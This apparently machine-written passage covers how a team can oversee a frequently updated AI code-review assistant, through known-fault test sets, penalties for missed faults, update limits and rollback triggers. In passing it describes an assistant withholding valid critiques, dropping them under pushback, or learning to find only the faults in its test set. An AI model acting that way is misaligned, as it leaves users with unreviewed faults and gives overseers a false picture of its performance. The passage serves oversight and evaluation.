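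Full audits can't keep up with a five-hour cycle, because 400 expert verdicts at 15 minutes per critique take 100 hours. The team can run a full audit for each major release and, between audits, test each new version by having it review a set of code with known faults. The team should keep this code out of the training data and replace part of it regularly, so that the assistant doesn't become good at finding only those faults.

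The team can also use the known faults to penalize the model for staying quiet. In the earlier example, staying quiet about the contested fault earned 0 and raising it earned −0.10. If the penalty for missing a real fault is m, staying quiet earns −0.9m on average, which is worse than −0.10 when m is above about 0.11. A very large penalty would encourage false alarms, so the team should check the share of invalid critiques whenever it raises m. Faults that human reviewers or customers find later can also count as misses.

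Records of withheld critiques, like those that Asada and colleagues studied, can help explain why the assistant didn't point out a fault. If it drafted a valid critique but withheld it, the reward may be discouraging it from giving critiques. If it never drafted one, it may be unable to find the fault.

Limits on each update reduce the harm from any mistakes that remain. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) presents a method for search that gives a new ranking no additional reward for placing items much higher than a trusted ranking would. Unlike an earlier safety method, which depended on a correct model of how users click, it makes no assumptions about users. In simulations, it prevented any notable loss of quality even when clicks were as misleading as possible. The guarantee covers rankings and may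 not apply to a model that writes text.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the team sets a limit that lets each update cut the frequency of a certain kind of critique by up to 20%. After five updates, which take about a day at Cursor's pace, the assistant could be raising it only 0.8⁵ = 33% as often. The team should therefore apply the limit to the total change since the last audited version as well as to the change since the previous update.

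Rollback triggers work best if the team sets them before a release. For critiques, they could include a drop in the number of known faults the assistant finds, a rise in vague comments or questions, and a rise in valid critiques that the assistant withdraws under pushback. If one version finds 70% of 400 known faults and the next finds 60% of another 400, the difference is about three times its standard error, which is a good reason to roll back. A threshold of two standard errors would be too sensitive for a team that makes 34 updates a week, because chance alone would trigger a rollback in about half the weeks.

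Someone also needs the authority to stop a release even when its metrics look good. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests are positive and the only evidence of the problems is testers' judgment.
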